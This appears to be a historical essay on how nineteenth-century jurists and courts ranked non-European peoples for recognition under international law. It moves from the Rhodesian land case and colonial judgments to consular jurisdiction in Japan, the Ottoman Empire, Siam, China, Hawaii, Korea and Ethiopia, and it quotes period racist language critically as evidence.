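King Lobengula sent envoys to London, and the Colonial Secretary replied in the Queen's name that a king gives a stranger an ox, not his whole herd. In October 1889 the Crown nevertheless chartered Rhodes's British South Africa Company and approved its acquisition of the Rudd Concession. Officials warned the company that a mining concession gave it no power to govern, and that it should check whether any armed police would be "acceptable to Lobengula". That year the Colonial Secretary wrote to the king that nobody could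 exercise jurisdiction in his country without his permission.

In mid-1890 the company sent an armed column into Mashonaland and promised the men land, though it had acquired only mineral rights. The Privy Council records that the British High Commissioner consented but mentions no consent from Lobengula. In May 1891 an Order in Council gave the High Commissioner power to govern there. The next month he proclaimed that courts would not recognise a chief's grants unless the British government approved them. Britain thus exercised jurisdiction in a country whose ruler it still acknowledged, and decided which of his grants were valid.

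Lobengula tried once more to exploit the rivalry among Europeans. In November 1891 he gave Eduard Lippert, a German financier outside Rhodes's group, the exclusive right to grant farms, building plots and grazing land. According to the document, white people were arriving in large numbers and the king wanted to appoint someone to deal with them. But Lippert could sell the concession, and the company soon bought it.

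### The war of 1893

In 1893 an Ndebele force attacked Shona people in and around the company's settlement at Victoria. According to the Privy Council, the force killed many of them and threatened the settlers. The company responded by invading the whole Ndebele kingdom. It had promised its volunteers farms, gold claims and a share of the captured cattle, so protecting Victoria was probably not its only aim.

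The invaders, who had machine guns and some help from the Crown's Bechuanaland police, fought three battles against forces of 5,000 to 8,000 men and took Bulawayo. Lobengula fled north and died in January 1894, reportedly of fever or smallpox. News of his death did not arrive until February, but Rhodes had told the volunteers in December that they would be the first to choose land.

The Shona had good reason to want protection from the raids, but the company's victory did not give them back their land, because the company also governed Mashonaland and kept granting farms there. A new Order in Council in July 1894 confirmed the company as administrator and provided for a commission to assign the Ndebele "sufficient and suitable" land, with the company keeping any minerals under it. The commission laid out two reserves in dry, remote country. In 1896 both the Ndebele and the Shona rose against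 the company, which needed imperial troops to defeat them.

### Who owned the rest of Rhodesia

By 1914 the company had granted a great deal of land to settlers, but a vast area remained ungranted, including the African reserves. The company claimed this land as its commercial property, while the settlers' elected representatives said it was public land. The British government referred the dispute to the Privy Council, where the Crown made its own claim.

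The Africans also had lawyers, and *Whoever owns the land, the natives do not* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2018) attributes their case to the Aborigines' Protection Society, a British humanitarian body. Lord Sumner, who gave the judgment, thanked the donors for helping people who were "incapable of urging, and perhaps unconscious of possessing, any case at all". Their lawyers argued that the Africans had owned the land since time immemorial and could lose it only by legislation or by their own consent. Since Parliament had passed no such law and the Africans had never consented, the lawyers said, the company could be no more than their trustee.

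Sumner began by ranking peoples. He said some tribes were "so low in the scale of social organization" that nobody could reconcile their ideas of rights with those of civilised society. Others had legal ideas "hardly less precise than our own", which a court could enforce once it had studied them. He placed the peoples of Southern Rhodesia nearer the first group. The First World War had kept their lawyers from collecting more evidence in Africa, and he did not think the court had power to order an inquiry.

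He then gave an argument that would have defeated the Africans' claim however their society was ranked. "Whoever now owns the unalienated lands," he concluded, "the natives do not." If their rights had not amounted to private property, the land was at the Crown's disposal after the conquest. If they had, the Crown had extinguished them in 1894 and 1898 by opening the country to settlers under its Orders in Council.

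This was fairly orthodox British constitutional law, since courts were unwilling to undo what the Crown had done with conquered territory. But Sumner also argued that African ownership of the whole country would have been "fatally inconsistent with white settlement", and that white settlement had succeeded. Its success proves only that somebody had overridden any rights the Africans had.

The company's claim under the Lippert Concession also failed. It argued that Lobengula had in effect sold his country by handing over every power over land that he knew of. Sumner replied that this was like saying a savage who sold ten bullocks, the most he could count, had sold a herd of hundreds. He read the concession as a personal contract and called it "valueless" as a title deed. He also objected that the company's reading would have left a whole people dependent on a stranger's good nature for gardens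 and pasture. His own ruling left them little better off, because the company administered even the reserves and could dispose of that land with the Crown's consent.

The land belonged to the Crown by conquest. The company could recover what it had spent on administration. Hansard shows that by July 1919 the government had appointed a commission under Lord Cave to examine its claim. The Spectator called the judgment "a model of good law and good sense".

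Lobengula's sovereignty helped the British keep Portugal out, supported Rudd's mineral rights, and later allowed the Crown to claim his territory by conquest. When he invoked it to object to British actions, it made very little difference. The Rudd Concession, which the judges treated as a private right that the Crown had always respected, survived the conquest, but his subjects lost their claims to their own fields.

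### Bonjon and Wi Parata

Colonial judges disagreed about whether peoples without a European-style state were political communities. In 1841, in Melbourne, then part of New South Wales, prosecutors charged an Aboriginal man named Bonjon with shooting another Aboriginal man, Yammowing. His counsel, Redmond Barry, argued that the court had no jurisdiction. He said British occupation might give the Crown a right to the soil, but no authority over the inhabitants' dealings with each other unless they had agreed to it. The prosecutor answered that if one Frenchman killed another in England, an English court would try him. That comparison assumed what Barry disputed, because a Frenchman in England has entered someone else's country and Bonjon had not.

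Judge John Walpole Willis strongly doubted that he could try the case. He described the Aboriginal peoples as "distinct, though dependent tribes" that governed themselves by their own customs. They had made no treaty, and he inferred from their many violent clashes with settlers that they had neither submitted nor accepted British supremacy. Britain had signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the Māori the year before, and he could not see why Aboriginal Australians were in a different position.

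Willis reserved a final decision, and the prosecution dropped the case. Judges in Sydney had already taken the opposite view in *R v Murrell* (1836), and theirs prevailed. In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889) the Privy Council described early New South Wales as "practically unoccupied", without settled inhabitants or settled law.

In New Zealand more than 500 chiefs signed a treaty, but it proved less helpful than Willis might have expected. In 1848 the Ngāti Toa people gave land at Porirua to the Anglican bishop for a school. The governor then formally granted the land to the bishop, but nobody built the school. Wi Parata, a Māori member of Parliament, sued to recover the land.

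In *Wi Parata v Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice James Prendergast ruled against Wi Parata. He said the Treaty of Waitangi was "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty, because the Māori had no body politic capable of ceding it. He also held that the Crown alone could judge whether it had dealt properly with Māori land rights, so a court could not question a Crown grant. Yet the British government had acknowledged New Zealand's independence before sending a naval captain to obtain the treaty, which on Prendergast's view it did not need.

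One case concerned a killing and the other a gift of land, but both depended on whether the local people had a legal order before the British arrived. Willis asked how the people in his case actually governed themselves, which witnesses could tell him. Prendergast looked for something resembling a European state and did not find it. The Privy Council rejected part of his approach in *Nireaha Tamaki v Baker* (1901), holding that New Zealand courts could examine whether the Crown had really extinguished a Māori title. Counsel cited that decision in the Rhodesian case, but it did not help the Africans.

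### What later courts rejected

In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had been *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, when Spain began colonising it in 1884. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the Court advised that it had not. The Court found that, whatever jurists had written, governments of that period had not treated land as *terra nullius* if its inhabitants were socially and politically organised. They had generally acquired such land through agreements with local rulers. The peoples of Western Sahara were nomads, but they had chiefs who could represent them, and Spain had relied on agreements with those chiefs.

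The Court therefore gave legal weight to the kind of document that Westlake had refused to accept as a title. Its historical account fits Africa better than Australia, where Britain had made no treaties with the inhabitants. It also presented the governments concerned rather favourably, given that they had signed agreements with chiefs and then disregarded them. The Court held that the territory's future should depend on the freely expressed will of its people, which was close to what Kasson had wanted. It found that neither Morocco nor Mauritania had shown a tie of sovereignty that could override this. Morocco nevertheless began moving into the territory within weeks.

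*Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992) changed Australian law. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people brought the case over their land in the Murray Islands, in the Torres Strait, and the High Court held by six to one that their title had survived British annexation. Justice Gerard Brennan rejected the idea that settlers could treat inhabited country as legally empty because they thought its people low in the scale of social organisation, and he directly criticised Sumner's ranking. Families on the islands had gardened known plots for generations, which was strong practical evidence of ownership.

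The judges kept Westlake's distinction between sovereignty and property, and used it to protect property. They held that an Australian court could not question the Crown's acquisition of sovereignty, but that sovereignty did not by itself make the Crown owner of all the land. They also kept part of Sumner's second argument. The Crown could extinguish native title by validly granting the land to someone else, as it had done across much of Australia. By four to three, they held that the common law did not entitle the former owners to compensation.

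## Whether the scheme was the law of its time

In *Western Sahara*, the judges gave more weight to what nineteenth-century governments had done than to what jurists had written. Lorimer's scheme looks different depending on which is used as evidence. According to *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought*, other British jurists rarely cited his account of recognition with approval. But several of them divided the world much as he did, and governments dealt with China on different terms from Belgium, whether or not they knew of his scheme.

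### How other jurists sorted the world

W. E. Hall divided states into those inside international law and those outside it. He thought this law came from European civilisation, so he presumed that it bound European states and their offshoots. Any other state could come under it only by unmistakably accepting all of it. He also had a class of imperfect members, such as protectorates, but they were imperfect because they lacked independence.

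Hall thought honour and self-interest would oblige European governments to follow their own rules towards "semi-civilised" states once those states knew enough to demand it, and long before anyone could expect those states to obey the rules in return. On this point he asked more of Europe than Lorimer, who made the ability to reciprocate a condition of recognition.

Westlake, a friend of Lorimer's, held a view closer to his. In his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1888, he proposed to count the populations outside the system of states by how close they came to regular government, and so complete "a Domesday Book of the world". He compared international society to a cricket club or a trade union, which enforces its rules by shunning those who break them. In his account, international society could also admit a neighbouring state to some of its rules without admitting it to all.

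Westlake's examples of partial membership were Turkey, Persia, China, Japan and Siam, which were also in Lorimer's middle zone. Like Lorimer, he identified these states by their consular courts, but he judged them more favourably. A consul could hold court in Canton only with local support, and Westlake took this as proof that China had an old and stable order of its own. He called such countries civilised, "though with other civilisation than ours".

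The German criminal lawyer Franz von Liszt also used three groups in his 1898 textbook. He thought that half-civilised states belonged to the legal community only to the extent of their treaties, and that a state dealing with peoples he called uncivilised was limited only by its own power and its sense of humanity.

In 1905 Lassa Oppenheim, a German-trained jurist who later succeeded Westlake at Cambridge, published a treatise that became the standard English work. He required a new member of the "Family of Nations" to be civilised and in constant contact with the existing members, to consent to the law, and to obtain the members' consent. By "civilised" he meant able to understand international law and act on it. He thought Persia, Siam, China, Korea and Abyssinia (Ethiopia) had not quite reached that level, so he considered them members for only some purposes.

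| Jurist | Groups | What admits a state | What outsiders are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorimer | Three | Will and power to reciprocate | Natural-law duties, including guardianship |
| Hall | Two | European origin, or unmistakable acceptance of the whole law | European good faith, from honour and interest |
| Westlake | Three | European civilisation, or courts and government that Europeans trust | Whatever the conscience of the governing state requires |
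| Liszt | Three | Civilisation, with treaties giving others a partial place | Humane treatment, as a moral matter |
| Oppenheim | Two, with some states partly inside | Civilisation and the consent of both sides | Whatever members choose |

Simpson cites a sentence in which Oppenheim says that members of the Family of Nations deal with states outside it by "discretion and not International Law". Hersch Lauterpacht, who edited later editions of Oppenheim's treatise, removed the sentence.

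In theory, Lorimer gave unrecognised peoples more rights than Westlake or Oppenheim did, including a right to fight for their separate existence. In his scheme, these peoples' legal claims rested entirely on natural law, which the later jurists dropped along with most of his talk about race.

The later tests had the advantage that a government could work to meet them. It could build courts and train judges, whereas it could not change its people's descent and was unlikely to change their religion. But jurists did not always apply the tests as they had stated them. Westlake counted Hawaii, Liberia and the Orange Free State as Christian members of international society and left out Abyssinia, whose kings had been Christian since the fourth century.

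Oppenheim listed King Leopold's Congo Free State as a member of the Family of Nations in 1905, a year after the British government had published Roger Casement's report on atrocities there. China was only partly inside. It is hard to see how a test of civilisation could rank the Congo above China unless it depended heavily on who ran the government.

### What the Institute of International Law asked

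In 1875 the Institute appointed a commission to consider how international law might apply to "the nations of the east". The Institute assumed that Europeans would decide whom to admit to the general community of international law, and it asked the commission whether these nations' beliefs differed too radically from those of Christian Europe for them to be admitted.

Two of the Institute's British members took opposite views of the Ottoman Empire in 1876. In a lecture that January, Lorimer called it a "phantom State" that the powers had protected with red tape. He wanted them to take over Constantinople, govern it jointly, and make the Turk "a pupil".

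Sir Travers Twiss, reporting on the Institute's discussions, argued that the Ottoman Empire had in effect been a peer of the Christian states even before 1856, because two European courts had received its ambassadors. He required Muslim states to renounce holy war, but he thought they could do this by making treaties of friendship with European states, and the Ottomans had already made many. Twiss judged the Ottoman government by what it had done, which was fairer than relying on a reading of the Koran, as Lorimer did.

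The Institute's members found no difference in ideas about treaties large enough to exclude Eastern states, but they were unwilling to give up consular jurisdiction. Their work narrowed to the courts, and at Munich in 1883 the Institute adopted draft rules of procedure for mixed cases in countries where foreign consuls had jurisdiction. This was close to the partial recognition in Lorimer's treatise of the same year, but the Institute had reached it without his theory of creeds.

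Joseph Hornung, a jurist from Geneva, dissented most sharply. In "Civilisés et barbares", a series of articles in the *Revue de droit international et de législation comparée* in 1885–86, he attacked Europeans for exploiting the peoples they called barbarous. The *Revue* was the journal most closely connected with the Institute, so its members could easily have read the articles.

Hornung still accepted that strong nations should lead weak ones and act as their guardians, but only in the interest of the weak nations and with the aim of emancipating them completely. This improved on Lorimer, who thought some peoples would need guardians permanently. But stating that aim does not prevent a guardian who profits from the arrangement from always claiming that emancipation is a generation away.

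### Typical or an embarrassment

A 2016 symposium on Lorimer in the *European Journal of International Law* (vol. 27, no. 2) included contributions from Stephen Tierney and Neil Walker, Martti Koskenniemi, Gerry Simpson, Karen Knop and Stephen Neff. Neff called his article on Lorimer's "dissident views" of war and neutrality "Heresy in Action". Koskenniemi, the best-known historian of the Institute's founders, stressed that Lorimer was idiosyncratic. He thought Lorimer's racism and elitism set him apart from most liberal jurists of the day, or at least from the views they expressed.

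Gevers (2021), in *Unwhitening the World*, objects that this makes racism look like one odd professor's fault and excuses the rest of the profession. He cites the sociologist Frank Füredi, who found that racial thinking was accepted in intellectual life until the late 1930s and that diplomats and politicians took Western superiority for granted. If international lawyers thought the same way, Gevers argues, they kept quiet about race because their views seemed too obvious to state.

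The argument from silence is weak, since a jurist who did not believe in racial hierarchy would also have been silent about it. But Gevers did not need it, because some of Lorimer's colleagues mentioned race. Westlake wrote in 1904 that Liberia's "men of other blood" had learnt European institutions on civilised soil, and that other states had accepted those institutions "as equivalent of European blood". Even Twiss, who conceded that Eastern civilisations might overtake Western ones, wanted the Western races to keep their "prestige among the Eastern Races" by administering justice honestly. Both men had race in mind, though neither made it into a system the way Lorimer did with his "jural ethnology".

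Simpson takes a middle position that fits this evidence. He regards the distinction between civilised and uncivilised states as fairly standard for the nineteenth century, and notes that positivists, who looked for law in what states did, drew it as readily as natural lawyers. But he also finds an undiluted racial element in Lorimer's work that was absent from that of some of Lorimer's contemporaries. Lorimer was also unusual in ranking nations by their wealth and forms of government. Twiss would have rejected such a ranking, since he held that all independent nations were "Peers and Equals" whatever their strength.

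Lorimer had little direct later influence. Simpson notes that James Crawford's *The Creation of States*, a leading modern work on statehood, lists him in its bibliography but hardly discusses him. The oddest exception is the Tokyo war crimes trial after the Second World War. Simpson mentions an account by the Scottish judge Lord Bonomy in which the tribunal's Australian president, William Webb, applied natural-law ideas drawn partly from Lorimer to the Japanese defendants. Another judge, Lord Patrick, also a Scot, disagreed with Webb. The idea of ranked recognition, by contrast, survived mainly through other writers. A 1947 textbook still required a state's inhabitants to have reached "a degree of civilisation".

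### Whether exclusion was built into sovereignty

Antony Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), thinks historians should focus less on individual prejudices. He argues that Europeans worked out what sovereignty was partly through their dealings with the peoples they colonised, whereas the usual account is that they first worked it out among themselves and later extended it to everyone else.

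He argues, roughly, that Victorian positivists traced law to the will of sovereign states, but many Asian and African communities looked like sovereigns too, since they had rulers, territory and laws. To exclude them, jurists added a further condition, membership of a society of civilised states, and let existing members decide who belonged. The condition was therefore part of the definition of a full sovereign, and in his view a jurist with no racial prejudice would have reached much the same result by applying it.

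Anghie's evidence comes from treatises, unequal treaties, the Berlin Conference and the later League of Nations mandates. He traces the pattern to the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who lectured on the conquest of the Americas in the 1530s. Vitoria accepted that Native Americans owned their land and that the law of nations covered them. But he argued that this law also gave Spaniards a right to travel and trade among them, and that Spain could go to war if they resisted. On this reading, inclusion in the law could harm a people as much as exclusion from it.

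Martin Clark's *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* focuses more on when the scheme developed. Phillimore and Twiss had used recognition mainly for new states in Europe and the Americas. Lorimer then made it a way of ranking all of humanity. From 1885, Westlake and others put the ranking into more technical language about government and territory, which made it useful for dividing up Africa. Clark thinks Oppenheim completed the process by using neutral-sounding definitions that hid the ranking within the concept of a state.

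This sequence is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Anghie's view, which holds that exclusion was part of sovereignty from the beginning and so implies that those who thought otherwise misunderstood their own subject. In 1854 Phillimore read treaties with African kingdoms as evidence of legal relations, and his definition of a state allowed this. Jennifer Pitts gives other examples in her work on Vattel, Burke and Scott, and shows that Europeans repeatedly argued for a wider law of nations and lost.

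Anghie could answer, with Vitoria in mind, that a wider law did not protect the peoples it included. Scott, for example, held Moroccan merchants to lighter legal duties but still let the Royal Navy keep what it had seized from them for breaking a blockade. This reply is fair about outcomes, but it does not show that the concept of sovereignty had to produce them. Anghie makes a good case that Victorian jurists built exclusion into the doctrine, though the example of earlier jurists suggests that the Victorians had a choice.

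Clark's evidence also has limits. He deliberately studies one national tradition through its leading books, and recommends newspapers, diaries and government papers mainly for testing how far an idea spread. A treatise by Westlake is good evidence of what a Cambridge law student learnt, but much weaker evidence of what the Foreign Office would have conceded to the Chinese minister.

### What the treaties show

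In *An Introduction to the History of the Law of Nations in the East Indies* (1967), Charles Alexandrowicz, a Polish-born jurist who taught in Madras, studied the treaties that European governments and trading companies made with Asian rulers between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. He concluded that the two sides had dealt with each other as sovereigns under a law of nations that did not depend on religion or continent.

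Alexandrowicz argued that nineteenth-century jurists narrowed the law of nations to a European club. In his view, they made recognition the source of membership, which turned states that had been making treaties for centuries into candidates for admission. He would therefore have seen Lorimer's middle zone as a demotion for these states, although Lorimer presented it as a step up.

In "The Idea of European International Law" (2006), Alexander Orakhelashvili extended the argument to the nineteenth century. He held that governments continued to treat many Asian and African communities as states, above all by making treaties with them and relying on those treaties. If law comes from what states do, as the positivists themselves held, then writers who called international law exclusively European had described it wrongly. The judges in *Western Sahara* used the same kind of evidence.

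The treaties were often grossly unequal, but unequal terms do not prove that the weaker party was not a state. Russia had to accept a neutral Black Sea in 1856, and France lost Alsace and paid a huge indemnity after its defeat in 1871, yet nobody concluded that either was no longer civilised. China's treaties were different because they took away its jurisdiction over foreigners for an indefinite period, whereas France never had to let German consuls try Germans in Paris.

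Clark gives a better answer, arguing that Westlake and Twiss acknowledged the standing of the communities they called primitive only so far as this helped colonial powers to exploit them. European agents in Africa needed rulers who could sign treaties but did not want those rulers to be able to enforce them. So even if all three scholars accept a treaty as genuine, Orakhelashvili counts its signatures as evidence of equality, while Anghie and Clark see them as evidence of how inequality worked.

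The earlier treaties are harder for Anghie and Clark to explain this way. In 1580 the English had to ask Murad III for trading privileges, and European traders in Mughal India also needed permission from local rulers. But Alexandrowicz probably made the period sound too friendly, since the Portuguese and Dutch used force to get some of their best terms.

How closely Lorimer's scheme matched the law of its time varies by grade. His middle grade described fairly well how governments dealt with China, Japan and Siam, and Westlake, Liszt and Oppenheim all accounted for such states. His grade of natural recognition fits the evidence much less well, because governments also made treaties with rulers in that grade. His finer ranking of full members was mostly a proposal for reform.

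When a government used a chief's treaty against its rivals but ignored it when dealing with the chief, Orakhelashvili can say that the government broke the law. Westlake would have said that no law between states protected the chief. The treaties alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether an obligation counts as law when one side cannot enforce it. Lorimer thought it did, even though he had put the chief in the lowest grade.

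### Hierarchy in recent writing

Some recent writers think the ranking never ended. New Left Review's *The Laws That Rule Us* discusses the historian Perry Anderson, who regards the international law that emerged after 1918 as "fundamentally discriminatory". Anderson thinks liberal powers shaped it to suit themselves, and that the same principle of hierarchy continued after 1945 under American dominance, despite the United Nations and its court. If he is right, Lorimer differed from other lawyers mainly by openly stating a hierarchy they preferred not to mention.

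The published rules did change, however. The United Nations Charter proclaims the sovereign equality of all its members, although it gives five of them a permanent veto in the Security Council. A small state can at least cite the Charter against a large one, whereas the treaties in force in 1883 would have undermined a Siamese minister's complaint about consular courts.

*The Difficult Target* (2026), a Review of Democracy interview with Koskenniemi, raises a related idea from the jurist Fuad Zarbiyev, who compares international law to the "dual state". The German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel used that term for a system in which ordinary law governs most of life but those in power can suspend it whenever they like. The interviewer mentions the common reply that nobody should judge a legal system only by the occasions when people disobey it. That is a reasonable defence of the law today, but a weak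 defence of the law in Lorimer's time, because the British consul at Foochow was obeying the treaty when he tried a case that no Chinese judge could hear.

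## How peoples changed grade and what a grade was worth

Lorimer had not worked out how a state would change grade. He expected the full members to notice its progress and examine its claim, but they had no timetable, and their merchants were usually content with things as they were. In practice, a state that wanted to move up had to renegotiate its treaties, one power at a time. Consular courts like the one at Foochow closed in Japan in 1899, in Turkey in 1923 and in China, for British and American defendants, in 1943. During the same half-century, the United States annexed Hawaii, Japan annexed Korea and Italy conquered Ethiopia.

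### Japan

In 1858 Japan signed commercial treaties with the United States, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. The treaties put foreigners in Japan under the jurisdiction of their own consuls and limited Japan's control over its tariff. They had no expiry date, though either side could ask for changes from 1872. A Japanese mission toured America and Europe from 1871 to 1873 and found no government willing to make substantial changes.

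In return for giving up their consular courts, the powers wanted a share in Japan's courts. In 1887 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, was close to a deal under which foreign judges would sit in cases involving foreigners and the powers would review Japan's new legal codes. His colleagues and the newspapers found this more humiliating than the consular courts, and he resigned. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, revised the plan to limit foreign judges to a few seats on the highest court. In 1889 a nationalist threw a bomb at Okuma, who lost a leg, and the government dropped the plan.

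On 16 July 1894 Britain gave way and agreed to end its consular jurisdiction in Japan after at least five years. In return, Japan opened the whole country to British residents and traders, who until then had mostly had to stay in the treaty ports. Japan also promised not to bring the treaty into force until its new legal codes were operating. The other powers made similar agreements, and the foreign courts closed in the summer of 1899. Japan recovered full control of its tariff in 1911.

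Lorimer's guess of twenty years was good. The courts closed sixteen years after his treatise, and the tariff restrictions ended after twenty-eight. His guess is more impressive because he thought most such differences would take far longer to disappear.

Legal reform probably made Japan's 1894 treaty with Britain possible, since Britain had asked for legal codes and Japan had spent more than twenty years producing them. Britain's wish for a friendly navy near Russia probably affected the timing. People often say that Japan won recognition as civilised by fighting. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzo joked in 1906 that Europeans had thought his country barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and civilised once it began killing people in Manchuria. But the dates don't quite fit that account. Fighting with China began nine days after Britain signed the treaty, and the war with Russia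 came a decade later. Even the tariff date followed from the terms of the treaty, which ran for twelve years once in force.

Japan's full recognition still had gaps. In 1905 a tribunal at The Hague held, by two votes to one, that Japan could not tax the houses foreigners had built on land they held under perpetual leases from the treaty-port days. In 1919, as one of the victorious powers at Paris, Japan asked for the League of Nations Covenant to include a sentence endorsing the equality of nations. Eleven of the seventeen votes favoured the proposal, but President Wilson, in the chair, ruled that the change needed unanimity.

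Japan also treated its neighbours much as the Western powers had treated it. It imposed consular jurisdiction on Korea in 1876, long before it escaped the same terms itself, and in 1896 it gained that right in China without having to grant it in return.

### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman government gained a formal title to membership first, in 1856, and then spent nearly seventy years trying to obtain the rights that went with it. At Paris the grand vizier, Âli Pasha, argued that the capitulations no longer suited a state the powers had just admitted to their public law. The other delegates agreed that the capitulations needed revising and proposed to discuss it later at Constantinople, but no revision followed.

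In the 1856 Treaty of Paris, the signatories promised to respect the Ottoman Empire's independence and territorial integrity, a promise that China and Japan never received. A few weeks later, Britain, France and Austria separately agreed to treat any breach as a cause for war. When Russia invaded in 1877, none of the three went to war.

The promise had some effect the next year. When Russia dictated peace terms in March 1878, Britain insisted that the signatories of 1856 had to approve any change to their settlement. At Berlin, Russia had to accept a much smaller Bulgaria under its influence. But Britain also had a fleet near Constantinople, and it took over the administration of Cyprus in its bargain with the sultan. Austria-Hungary took over Bosnia. France occupied Tunis in 1881 and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, although Tunis and Egypt were still nominally Ottoman.

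The Ottoman government abolished the capitulations on its own authority in the autumn of 1914, while the European powers were fighting each other. The powers all protested, including Germany, which had just made a secret alliance with the Ottomans. After the Ottoman defeat, the Allies restored the capitulations in the Treaty of Sèvres of 1920. Turkish nationalists rejected the treaty and beat a Greek army in Anatolia. In 1923 the Allies signed a new treaty at Lausanne that abolished the capitulations completely.

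Turkish courts cannot have improved much between 1920 and 1923, during a war. The main change was that Turkey had an army the Allies did not want to fight. Turkey is therefore one of the clearest cases of promotion by force, clearer than Japan.

### Siam and China

Siam accepted consular jurisdiction and a three per cent import duty in its treaty with Britain in 1855. In 1892 King Chulalongkorn hired Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian lawyer and the main founder of the Institute of International Law, as his general adviser. Few people were better placed to explain Siam's rights to Europe. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok. Britain advised Siam to settle, and Siam gave up its claims to the land east of the Mekong, which covered most of present-day Laos.

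In 1896 Britain and France agreed not to send troops into the Chao Phraya basin, the centre of Siam. This agreement, to which Siam was not a party, probably did more for the kingdom's survival than any treaty Siam had signed.

Siam then regained some of its jurisdiction by ceding land. In 1907 it ceded three provinces, now in western Cambodia, and France gave up consular jurisdiction over its Asian subjects in Siam. In 1909 Siam transferred its rights over four Malay states to Britain, which agreed to let Siamese courts try British subjects. If the defendant was a British subject of non-Asian descent, a European adviser sat as a judge and his opinion prevailed. Siam later joined the Allies in the First World War, and the United States gave up its consular courts in a treaty of 1920. The European powers followed over the next few years, and the last restrictions ended in the late 1930s.

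In 1902 Britain promised China a form of promotion, agreeing to surrender its jurisdiction there once it was satisfied with Chinese laws and their administration. Britain would be the judge, as in Lorimer's theory. In 1926 a commission of the treaty powers inspected China's courts and prisons and recommended more reform before the powers gave up their jurisdiction. The recommendation had some basis, since local generals did interfere with judges. But the powers also had trading communities in Shanghai that liked having their own courts.

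By then China had belonged to the League of Nations for six years, as a founding member. Germany and Austria had lost their privileges in China through the First World War, and Soviet Russia had renounced its own. A German merchant in Shanghai therefore faced a Chinese judge while a British merchant did not, a difference that the quality of Chinese justice cannot explain.

Britain and the United States signed treaties giving up their jurisdiction in China on 11 January 1943. Japan already occupied Shanghai and the other main treaty ports, so the two powers could no longer hold courts there. They also wanted to keep China in the war, and Japan had announced a similar concession to its own client government in Nanjing two days earlier. In 1945 China received a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. The speed of these changes suggests that Chinese law had not been the real obstacle.

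### Hawaii and Korea

Hawaii had a better legal position than any of these states for most of the century. In February 1843 a British captain seized the islands without orders, and his admiral restored them in July. That November Britain and France declared that Hawaii had a government capable of conducting foreign relations, and promised each other never to take possession of it. Hawaii's courts tried foreigners, and its consuls worked in ports around the world. Under a treaty of 1871 it could claim consular jurisdiction in Japan, which King Kalākaua offered to give up when he visited Tokyo in 1881. Hawaii therefore held a privilege over Japan, although Lorimer put Japan in his middle zone and left Hawaii off his list, which presumably placed it in his lowest.

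Britain and France kept their promise, apart from a French raid on Honolulu in 1849. The United States had never joined it. American sugar planters came to dominate Hawaii's economy, and in January 1893 a group drawn largely from the foreign community overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani while American marines stood nearby. President Cleveland's investigator concluded that the American minister had helped them, and Cleveland refused to go ahead with annexation. In 1897 more than 21,000 people signed a petition against annexation, and the annexation treaty lacked the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Congress instead annexed Hawaii in July 1898 by joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority.

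Hawaii's standing gave President Cleveland grounds for objecting and delayed annexation for about five years, but it did not put the queen back on her throne.

Recognition may have harmed Korea. Its kings had long paid tribute to the emperor of China, who might have protected them. The 1876 treaty with Japan began by declaring Korea an independent state with the same sovereign rights as Japan, and in 1895 China, defeated by Japan, had to recognise Korea's full independence. Both clauses raised Korea's formal status, but they also removed the main obstacle to Japanese control, which was Korea's tie to China.

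In 1882 the United States agreed to use its good offices if another power treated Korea unjustly. Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and territory in February 1904, at the start of its war with Russia. In November 1905, with troops in Seoul, Japan made Korean ministers sign a treaty giving it control of Korea's foreign relations. The emperor, Gojong, appealed to the United States, which declined to act and closed its legation. In 1907 he sent three envoys to the second Hague conference, but the delegates refused to seat them because Japan now controlled Korea's foreign relations. Japan then forced Gojong to abdicate, and it annexed Korea in 1910.

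### Ethiopia

Italy and Ethiopia quarrelled over a treaty they signed at Wuchale in 1889. The Amharic text allowed Emperor Menelik to use Italy's diplomats to deal with other powers, but in the Italian text he agreed to do so, and Italy told the other powers that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Most of them accepted this. Menelik renounced the treaty, and on 1 March 1896 his army destroyed an Italian force at Adwa. That October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's full independence.

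Oppenheim still counted Ethiopia as only a partial member. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed how to protect their interests there if the empire broke up, without including its government in the negotiations. Ethiopia joined the League in 1923, with Italy voting in favour, after promising to act against slavery and control arms imports.

The Covenant obliged League members to respect and preserve each other's territory against external aggression, which was more than Lorimer's middle grade had offered. Before Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, it in effect asked the League to demote the country, saying that Ethiopia had not suppressed slavery, had broken the conditions of its entry, and could not claim equality with civilised members.

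Ethiopia had slavery, and its government had been slow to abolish it. Failure to meet the League's conditions might have justified expelling Ethiopia, but it would not have given Italy a right to the country. The other members rejected Italy's argument and found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. They imposed sanctions that left out oil, and Britain kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy used mustard gas, which violated a treaty both states had joined. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936, and the League ended its sanctions in July. British and Ethiopian forces restored the emperor in 1941.

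| State | Lorimer's grade | Rights it held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Partial | Treaties and envoys; jurisdiction over foreigners from 1899, free tariff from 1911 | Full member and colonial power |
| Ottoman Empire | Partial, despite its admission in 1856 | Place at congresses and a promise of territorial integrity; foreign courts remained | Lost most of its territory; its successor Turkey ended the capitulations in 1923 |
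| Siam | Partial | Treaties and envoys; foreign courts until the twentieth century | Independent, but ceded land to France and Britain |
| China | Partial | Treaties and envoys; British and American courts until 1943 | Independent, but lost Taiwan to Japan and leased ports to European powers |
| Hawaii | Not on his list | Treaties and its own courts over foreigners; Anglo-French promise of 1843 | The United States annexed it in 1898 |
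| Korea | Not on his list | Treaties; American good offices; foreign courts | Japanese protectorate in 1905, annexed in 1910 |
| Ethiopia | Not on his list | Treaty independence from 1896; League membership from 1923 | Italy conquered it in 1936; independent again in 1941 |

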